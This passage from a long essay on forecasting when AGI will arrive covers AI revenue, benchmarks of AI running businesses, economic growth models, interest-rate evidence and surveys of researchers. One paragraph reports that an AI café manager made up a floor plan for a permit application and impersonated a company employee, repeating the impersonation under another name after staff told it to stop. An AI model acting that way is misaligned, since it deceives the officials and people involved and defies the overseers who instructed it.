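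Patel instead attributes the slow adoption to the models themselves. In his December essay he calls slow diffusion "cope", meaning an excuse for what the models can't do. Following the writer Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants find useful work almost at once. A truly human-like AI would fit in more easily, he says, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and an employer could hire another copy of a worker who had already proved good. If Patel is right, low revenue is evidence that AGI is far off, whereas Narayanan's view is that revenue could stay low for years after AI had the necessary abilities.

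The spread of coding agents supports Patel's explanation. Programmers adopted them within weeks when Claude Opus 4.5 made them dependable enough at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also finds that people have taken up AI faster than most earlier technologies. But hospitals, unlike programmers, usually have to ask a regulator before installing a new tool. Immigrant doctors and lawyers have to satisfy licensing rules before they can practise, so even a perfect AI worker might have to wait for permission to work in those professions.

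Narayanan blames unreliable AI agents as well as institutions. He and his colleagues measured whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes, recognise their own mistakes and avoid disastrous ones. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most benchmarks don't distinguish between the two. An agent that scores 70% may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which an employer can then safely give it, or it may fail unpredictably at any task.

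Critics of the theory accept that AI's effects may be slow at first but deny that they will remain so. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that it doesn't follow from a gradual start that AI is continuous with past technologies. *Lab vs. Life* explains when AI might differ from them. Waymo's self-driving cars took two decades to develop because engineers had to test every stage on real roads. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. If AI research resembles chess, AI could improve very quickly before the rest of the economy has adapted.

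Narayanan and Kapoor have not shortened their estimate of decades, but they now give more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the theory holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress toward self-improving AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the effects.

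### What revenue can show about AGI

Anthropic's revenue suggests that AI is becoming useful as well as impressive. By May 2026 the company was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year. Wiblin calculated that over the previous five and a half months this rate had been growing at a pace that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. If that pace had continued, Anthropic's revenue would have equalled the output of the whole world early in 2028. The company was also charging more than it spent on running its models, and its margin over that cost had risen from 38% to more than 70% in a year.

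Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed sharply, though it remained very fast. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, or from about 35-fold to between four- and fivefold at an annual rate. The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

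These sales settle the older dispute over whether AI is useful, because businesses don't spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless. Wiblin now considers the argument over. Anthropic's $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, so it alone is within a factor of 300 of Erdil's $20 trillion. In December 2025, Patel had said the industry's revenue was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, too low.

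Even so, revenue is an ambiguous measure of how much work AI can do. Erdil's threshold assumes that AI companies would charge about as much as the workers they replace. But if competition drove prices down to the 3% of human cost that Redwood Research found, AI could do all $20 trillion of remote work for $600 billion a year. Revenue could also become enormous if AI were extremely good at only programming and a few other things. A forecaster would learn more from knowing which occupations the money comes from, and whether customers use AI to replace whole jobs or to help the people who do them.

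In May 2026, Yarrow Bouchard, who had objected to Schubert's use of revenue trends, offered a bet on Anthropic's annualised revenue. It had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion, or nearly sevenfold a year, and another year at that rate would take it to $200 billion. Bouchard would win if it was below $200 billion on June 1, 2027, and the loser would give a nominal sum, such as $20, to a charity of the winner's choice.

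Based on the third-quarter figures, the bet would be close. Counting from the middle of that quarter, Anthropic needs to grow by about 40% a quarter to reach $200 billion in time. If it keeps growing at 47%, it will get there with a little to spare, but if growth slows much further, it won't. The result would help show how long the trend lasts, but it would be weak evidence about AGI, because a company could earn $200 billion from coding tools alone, or fall short for lack of chips to serve its customers.

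### Putting AI in charge of a business

Trials of AI on realistic work address the question more directly. They cover very different shares of a job, and AI performs worse the closer the work is to a whole job. The table gives Wiblin's figures as of early July 2026.

| Trial | The work | Earlier position | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Separate, well-specified tasks from 44 professions | AI beat the human about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders preferred the human's answer less than 5% of the time |
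| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated vending machine business with $500 to start | About $1,000 at the end (mid-2025) | About $10,000, against more than $60,000 for a good human |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | – | Everything completed in about 3% of tasks |
| Café in Stockholm | A real business with two human baristas | $18,000 in the bank at the start | $2,000 left after two months |
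| Shop in San Francisco | A real shop | $94,000 in the bank at the start | $64,000 left after about three months |

GDPval, which OpenAI created with the help of professionals who had at least 14 years' experience, shows the largest improvement. But people graded the original answers and AI graded the later ones, perhaps more generously than people would have. Wiblin still believes the improvement is real, because less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers. The tasks also come with clear instructions, so they leave out the part of a job where someone has to work out what needs doing.

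In Vending-Bench 2, the AI runs a simulated business by itself. Earnings rose tenfold in a year, but the $60,000 figure is the creators' estimate of what a good player could make. The best strategy is also odd, since it involves talking suppliers into almost giving their goods away and selling only high-margin items, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some newer models earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so a lower score can reflect better conduct rather than weaker ability.

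The company Andon Labs runs the café and the shop, and has handed nearly all of their management to AI. In Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona hired the baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for permission to put tables outside. It also made up the floor plan for that application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence. When the staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It bought 120 eggs although the café can't cook them, and sometimes failed to order coffee. The café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but it was losing about $8,000 a month, so its remaining money would last about a week.

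Luna, the manager in San Francisco, handles day-to-day work reasonably well but does hardly any long-term planning. It ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the spare ones on sale. Rent accounted for most of the shop's losses.

Andon Labs has no matching shop under a human manager, so it is hard to judge how badly the two managers did. Wiblin points out that most new cafés fail anyway. With only two businesses, a poor location could also explain much of the result. The specific mistakes are better evidence than the bank balances, since a competent human manager would be unlikely to invent a floor plan or impersonate a colleague twice.

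Another project, the AI Village, gives groups of models modest real-world tasks. The models have raised $2,000 for charity and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Earlier models strayed from their tasks and needed people to intervene. Newer ones keep working but spend too much time planning.

### Whether the gap is closing

People in the field call work "clean" if it has clear instructions and a quick way to check the result, and "messy" if it doesn't. AI is improving at both. Wiblin says models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" in the messy trials, but he knows of no evaluation that measures whether they are improving faster at clean or messy work. Kapoor and colleagues believe there is a "growing chasm" between the two.

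The available scores can't settle this, because they use different units. Nobody can say whether going from $1,000 to $10,000 in a simulated business is more or less progress than going from 40% to 95% on GDPval. Scores for whole jobs can also hide progress on the parts. Suppose a month's work has 20 requirements, and an AI meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 about 3% of the time, the same as the best score on AA-Briefcase. If its success rate on each requirement rises to 95%, it will meet all 20 about 36% of the time. The gap between its success rates on single requirements and on the whole job would look wide for years and then narrow quickly.

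Wiblin explains the sudden usefulness of coding agents in a similar way. As models became less likely to make a mistake at each step, delegating a long task eventually became quicker than doing it oneself. If models fail at messy jobs for the same reason, forecasters should expect sudden improvement there too.

But many failures aren't independent. Luna could carry out every daily task perfectly and still lose money if it never considered what kind of shop would make a profit. METR's rule of thumb is that, among software tasks a model completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. Letting the model try again helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes. To do without people, an employer needs AI that can also complete the tasks it now always fails.

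Much therefore depends on how well progress on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones. This carry-over disappointed forecasters in 2025. If it is strong enough, developers may only need to continue their current approach. Otherwise, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at management. Wiblin says that outsiders still know very little about the size of this effect, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. He moved his own AGI timeline about one year earlier because of evidence from the first half of 2026. Poor performance on messy work was the only item on his list that suggested a later date, and he still saw a real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s.

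For forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development, the most relevant messy job is AI research. Narayanan's group tests agents on this work by giving them a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published. The agents can't look up the answer, and the expert reviewers have spent months thinking about the problem. Kapoor and colleagues report that in the first tests, the reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. These results come from only two case studies, and the group plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. Accepted papers on open-ended problems would be a stronger reason to expect AGI soon than a profitable café, because the same skills could help build the next generation of AI.

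## Economic growth and market prices as evidence

If AI could take over research and most other work, economic growth should eventually speed up. Some forecasters therefore use faster growth as their milestone. Others look at market prices for signs that investors expect it.

### Growth as the milestone

In a podcast debate released in March 2025, Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed when economic growth, perhaps in the United States, would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15. The economist Basil Halperin notes in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that American growth is now 2% or 3% and reached only about 4% in the late 1990s.

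A forecaster who defines AGI by economic growth will usually give a later date than one who defines it by ability. After AI can do remote work, companies still have to adopt it, and much of the economy is physical work. A month after the debate, Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. Someone could therefore report that he expected AGI around 2045 or around 2060, depending on the definition. Barnett also separated ability from growth, and was unsure that growth would exceed 30% a year even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run.

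The two men disagreed less about economics than about "agency", the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it along the way. Barnett thought AI had mastered games, language and mathematics within a decade and might have only one or two such fields left to master. Erdil replied that those successes had taken a billionfold increase in computing power. He thought companies might increase it another thousandfold by 2030, which would perhaps be enough for AI to master one more field, and that field might not be agency.

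He cited a game in which a player earns $3 for finding a password hidden in one of ten files but pays $1 to open each file. Finding the password costs more than $5 on average, so a sensible player would decline, but the models played anyway. The coding agents of 2026 are evidence for Barnett's view, because they finish long projects, which requires following a plan. The café and shop that AI managers ran at a loss are closer to the kind of failure Erdil had in mind.

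### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a much smaller effect. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks over ten years and cut their costs by 14.4% on average:

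0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The estimated productivity gain is less than 0.07% a year. But the calculation assumes that AI will change only 4.6% of tasks, which rules out AGI. It estimates how much AI will add to productivity if AGI doesn't arrive, so using it as evidence that AGI is far off would be circular.

The same formula gives a much larger gain for AI that can do all remote work. By Erdil's figures, this work is worth about 28% of American GDP. If AI did it for 3% of what humans cost, as Redwood Research found for software tasks, the gain would be 0.28 × 0.97, or 27%, about 40 times Acemoglu's figure. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it would understate a change this large. It also doesn't account for companies being able to make more workers.

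### Growth when companies can build workers

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) start by supposing that AI can replace people across most of the economy. They call growth explosive if world output in one year is more than 30% above its previous peak. Growth that fast is so far from normal experience that people mishear the claim. According to Epoch AI, a development economist at a dinner assumed that Besiroglu meant 30% per decade, or about 2.7% a year.

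Today, a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. With AI, it could also use its output to build AI workers, who would produce more output. Some of them would do research too, so doubling the number of workers and machines could more than double output, and growth would keep accelerating. This could happen even though new ideas get harder to find. Using a published estimate of how much harder, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates if 10% more workers and machines raise output by more than about 6.8% with technology unchanged.

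They also calculate what it would take to reach 30% growth without any new technology. If *s* is the share of output that the economy invests, the cost of building an AI worker must satisfy:

cost per AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

One estimate puts the cost of an AI worker with the computing power of a human brain at about $15,000. The economy would then need to invest 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. If chips and machines lost 30% of their value each year, it would need to invest 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached. But if a worker needs ten times as much computing power, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, the cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

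Bottlenecks are a common objection to these models. If AI made every task but one almost free, that task would still limit output. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the limit depends on the share of tasks that still need people and on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another (the elasticity of substitution). The table assumes a moderate elasticity of one half and unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks.

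| Tasks that still need people | Total rise in output | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | Growth per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100-fold | 58% | 17% |
| 25% | 16-fold | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 4-fold | 15% | 5% |

Bottlenecks alone therefore don't rule out explosive growth, but slow adoption might. Assuming unlimited AI labour is also optimistic, since all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

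Governments could also restrict AI, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth because the gains would be so large. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out. Even so, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

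Epoch's *GATE* (2025) adds investment decisions to this loop. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises output, and some of that output pays for more AI. Users set how much computing power full automation needs, so GATE assumes that enough computing power will automate everything, whereas Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect only a few tasks. Neither model can show which assumption is right. GATE also leaves out AI's contribution to research outside AI, which makes its growth estimates too low. It doesn't account for any shortage of training data either, which could make its predicted dates for automation too early.

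Growth models should hardly change a forecaster's date for AGI defined by ability, since they mostly assume when that ability will arrive. At most, they show that companies have a strong reason to keep investing. They matter much more to a forecaster who defines AGI by a threshold of economic growth. That forecaster should add years for adoption and allow for growth never reaching the threshold.

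### What economists expect

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) cites a survey in which the median date for human-level machine intelligence was before 2050 among AI researchers and after 2070 among economists, though the answers depended on how the question was asked. In a 2023 survey of European economists, 64% chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to 4–6% a year over the next decade, though many commented that the increase would be smaller. The other 36% expected no change.

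The economists in the survey Schubert discussed expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even with rapid AI progress. If the standard for AGI were 5% growth, AGI would still not have arrived by then, even though AI would have overtaken the best human researchers and programmers two decades earlier.

Economists have no special knowledge of when AI will match human abilities, and the older surveys came before the coding agents of 2026, so the 2070 date is little reason to push back a forecast. Their growth estimates deserve more weight, because economists know more about how slowly new technologies raise output. But the table above gives 5% growth when AI automates only half of all tasks over thirty years, so an estimate of 3.5% requires even slower adoption, tighter bottlenecks or a shortage of AI labour.

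### The interest-rate argument

In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors don't expect AGI soon, because if they did, interest rates would be much higher. They used a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

real interest rate = impatience + *σ* × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things now, partly because they might not live to enjoy them later. The multiple *σ* measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and may want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. With 1% impatience and a *σ* of 1, the real rate is 3% if people expect growth of 2%, 11% if they expect 10%, and 31% if they expect 30%. The prospect of extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to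 save if they may not live to spend the money.

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either AGI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong. They didn't use share prices because AGI could raise or lower them. Faster growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, adds that investors may buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income, so high prices for these shares could reflect fear of AGI as much as hope for profits.

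Past data support the link between growth and rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth. This evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests, because the periods overlap and the four economies move together. The 2023 paper adds data on inflation expectations from 89 countries, but none of these data cover growth near 30%.

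By March 31, 2026, the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, which Halperin said was the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought it was far lower than it would be if investors were confident of explosive growth within the next decade or two. But he accepted that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth. AI companies' borrowing to build data centres had probably raised rates too, which could happen whether or not investors expected AGI.

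### How much a chance of AGI would raise rates

The 31% figure applies if investors are certain of explosive growth, but most forecasters see only some chance of it. Chow and his co-authors point out that investors care less about outcomes in which they will be so rich that extra money hardly matters. This greatly reduces the effect on long-term bonds.

Suppose a 30-year bond would yield 2% a year without AGI, and its repayment would be worth nothing to investors after extinction or extreme abundance. If investors see a 50% chance that one of these happens before the bond matures, they will pay half as much for it. That adds only 2.4 percentage points to its annual yield. The table shows the largest increase possible at different probabilities.

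| Chance of extinction or extreme abundance before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |

The rise in the 30-year rate from 1.6% to 2.75% could therefore mean that investors raised their estimate of the chance of such an outcome from zero to about 29%. It could also have nothing to do with AI, since the same rate had already risen from below zero to 1.6% between March and December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out.

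Ten-year bonds provide a better test, because a 50% chance of explosive growth in time to affect them would raise their yields by several percentage points. But this still tests whether investors expect explosive growth, not whether they expect AGI. If growth rose from 2% to 3.5%, as the surveyed economists expected, the formula gives a rate increase of only 1.5 points. An investor who agreed with those economists could expect AGI by 2030 and still buy bonds at close to today's rates.

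### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the benefits may go mainly to people who own AI, in which case everyone else would have no reason to save less. Chow and his co-authors answer that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would rise if the wealthy expected to become much richer.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has shown that whether interest rates rise or fall depends on the model. In one paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return over the safe rate that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points. In Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because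 their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control, and interest rates rise. If reasonable models can give opposite results, low rates are much weaker evidence that AGI is far off.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AGI made existing goods cheaper, people would have less reason to save. But if it led to something new and expensive, such as a treatment that added decades to their lives, they might save more to afford it.

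Others doubt that investors have any reason to correct a mistaken interest rate. Someone who bets on AGI and waits for it to arrive will by then be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that no financial analyst gets paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. But an investor doesn't have to wait for AGI. If other investors came to expect it and the 30-year rate rose by one percentage point, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its value, and anyone who had bet against the bond would profit immediately. The risk is that other investors may not change their minds for many years.

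### Bond yields around model releases

Investors seem to respond to AI news, though not as the formula implies. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks.

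To check whether this was a coincidence, the two economists repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce results this extreme about 4% of the time, allowing for the number of bonds they tested. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is usually too high to rule out chance.

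They then divided the releases according to how Metaculus forecasters had revised their median date for general AI. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13, and yields fell mainly around those 17. So when forecasters moved their AGI date earlier, rates tended to fall, although the formula implies they should rise.

In the simplest model, this means an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. These changes are small, but their total is hard to believe. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that an earlier version of the study implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points in total. Andrews and Farboodi suggest other explanations, for example that AI might enrich people who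 save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

Björkegren repeated the analysis with 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases but rose about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. His results make Andrews and Farboodi's finding about good news look fragile, though Andrews and Farboodi used a later sample and a different set of models.

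These studies weaken the claim that bond investors ignore AI. But forecasters can't convert a change in yields into a change in their predicted date for AGI until economists can explain why yields fall after some releases and rise after others.

### How far low rates should move a forecast

How much low interest rates should reduce a forecast depends on how likely investors would be to push rates up if AGI were coming. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and thinks that if it is coming, there is a 40% chance investors would already have pushed rates well above today's level. Low rates then have a 60% probability if AGI is coming and are nearly certain if it isn't, so the forecast should fall from 50% to about 38%. If the forecaster thinks the chance of investors having raised rates is only 10%, the forecast should fall to about 47%. Given the doubts about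 growth, inequality and the direction of the effect, a reduction within this range seems reasonable.

Low interest rates alone can't justify near-certainty that AGI is far off. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates and asset prices as supporting evidence. To lower an estimate from 20% to 1% because of low rates alone, a forecaster would have to be about 96% sure that investors would have seen AGI coming and pushed rates up.

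Forecasters should also count this evidence only once. Rates were low in 2023 too, so if a forecaster took them into account then, the fact that they are still fairly low is no reason to push the date back again.

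## The influence of other forecasters

Forecasters who study interest rates are drawing on investors' opinions. They also draw on one another's opinions, and some record when they do. In 2021, when Lifland's median was 2060, he discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought those fields attracted people with short timelines. In 2024 he spent a lot of time around such people, and by the middle of the year his median had moved from 2038 to 2035. In his history of these forecasts for the AI Futures Project, Lifland says he forgets exactly why it moved, but thinks spending time around them was at least part of the reason.

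Other people also influenced Kokotajlo's revisions in 2025. In February he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had developed. In August he gave the end of 2029 as his forecast, a day after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, who had just moved his own forecast later.

Kokotajlo had heard arguments, which he could check for himself. Lifland doesn't mention an argument for his 2024 revision, so he may simply have given more weight to opinions he was hearing more often.

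### When other people's opinions are evidence

The best reason to defer to other people is that they may have evidence you lack. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before estimating how much its progress had sped up. Outsiders can't read the material Anthropic redacted, but they can give some weight to what the researchers concluded from it.

Forecasters who defer to others go wrong when they treat several opinions from one source as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, then hears an engineer at an AI company say it will. The forecaster thinks the engineer is twice as likely to say this if it is true, so the estimate rises to 33% (odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4). Four more people, whose opinions the forecaster gives the same weight, then say the same thing. If all five reached their views independently, the original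 odds should be multiplied by 32, which raises the estimate to 89%. But if the other four are repeating what the engineer told them, the estimate should stay at 33%.

Most opinions overlap only partly. If the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, five of them provide about as much information as 1.7 independent estimates, and a thousand provide just under as much as two. A forecaster who has already consulted a few people in one circle will therefore learn more from someone outside it than from another member.

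The people giving the most urgent warnings in November 2026 belong to the same circle. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board. Cotra works at METR, whose report prompted many of the month's revisions, and is married to Christiano. They may all be right, but a reader shouldn't treat their warnings as independent.

Deference can also produce agreement without any new evidence about AI. If two forecasters have medians of 2030 and 2050 and each moves halfway toward the other, both will say 2040. To limit this effect, one AI safety researcher usually publishes probabilities close to those they held before deferring to anyone. When this researcher takes other people's opinions into account, their forecast widens and its median moves later, but they also give very early dates a higher probability.

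### Who becomes a forecaster

Lifland's 2021 discount corrected for selection. Suppose people's estimates of when AGI will arrive are spread evenly from 2030 to 2060. If only those with estimates before 2040 find the subject urgent enough to work on, the average estimate in the field will be 2035, ten years earlier than the average among everyone. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk was 2033, earlier than in most surveys of AI experts.

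The right discount for selection is hard to estimate, because some people join a field after noticing evidence that others missed. Selection also can't easily explain why people already in the field change their minds. If they joined partly because their first estimates happened to be too early, learning more should usually move their dates later, but in 2026 their dates moved earlier.

Other groups of experts have selection problems too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about their field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see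 new models first, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, whose work on reinforcement learning had made him expect slower progress, argued in 2026 that people should respond to expert disagreement with broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. To justify a narrow range, a forecaster would have to think it very unlikely that the people who disagree have the more accurate view, but when two equally good judges disagree, each has the more accurate view about half the time.

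Ord adds that many of these experts have broad forecasts. In the forecast he discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he put the chance of its arriving by then at only 27%. His 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that AGI could come next year or six presidential terms later, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

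Ord suggests that combining the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 is a reasonable approach. This means averaging their probabilities for each date, not their medians. If three experts give AGI by 2035 chances of 80%, 45% and 15%, the combined forecast is 47%. If the first expert then moves to 95%, the combined forecast rises only to 52%. When one expert changes their mind, someone who follows Ord's advice will therefore revise much less than that expert does.

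The result still depends on whom one counts as an expert. Replacing the person at 45% with an economist at 5% lowers the combined forecast from 47% to 33%. Equal weights make sense only if the experts have similarly good evidence. A forecaster who has found a definite mistake in one expert's model shouldn't keep giving that expert's forecast a third of the weight for the sake of humility.

Scott Alexander defers to people he disagrees with mainly for the latest dates in his forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he estimates a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 partly because smart people, such as the proponents of "AI as normal technology", think it could take that long.

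The researcher who publishes their views before deferring agreed with much of Ord's argument, but replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines because an early AGI would be more dangerous, a world like today's is easier to plan for, and work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes later. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives within three years, and that an hour's work does four times as much good if it does. That possibility accounts for 57% of the work's expected value (0.25 × 4 = 1, against 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for later arrival). Somebody can therefore spend most of their time preparing for AGI by 2029 while thinking it will probably come later, and an observer who infers their forecast from their work will get it wrong.

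Ord agrees that governments and academics should prepare more for an early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

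### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys seem to offer a way to look beyond a small circle of forecasters. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. AI Impacts' newest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, and its forecast dates appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the date by which respondents as a group gave each milestone a 50% chance of having arrived.

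| Survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The two columns differ by much more than any of these revisions, and the difference is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

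Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and about all occupations differ. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of harder cases. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks.

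A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. The researchers asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was by given years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach given probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away and the second group put it 17 years away, a difference larger than that year's revision to the forecast.

Each round used both wordings, so the change from one round to the next is more reliable than the date in any single round. But that change doesn't show that individuals revised their forecasts. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals, while the 2022 survey had 738 from two conferences. Researchers from the added venues had similar opinions, so the broader sample probably didn't cause the shift.

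Oddly, forecasts for specific abilities hardly moved. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Some of the 13-year shift may therefore reflect forecasters' general impression of AI more than new beliefs about what it can do.

The 2023 survey also used much the same method as Robin Hanson's 2012 forecast of a century or more. It asked respondents how far their own areas had come toward human-level performance while they had worked in them. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 years. Sceptics who rely on Hanson's estimate should take this newer result into account.

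The analysts' choices also affect the dates. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must decide which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves into one forecast.

The 2042 date also predates the coding agents that changed many forecasters' minds. AI Impacts published it only recently, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio, about 10% of those invited replied. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

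A newer, much smaller poll gave very different answers. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. But 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small, and its definition too loose, to show that researchers' median forecast has moved from the 2040s to the late 2020s.

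### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

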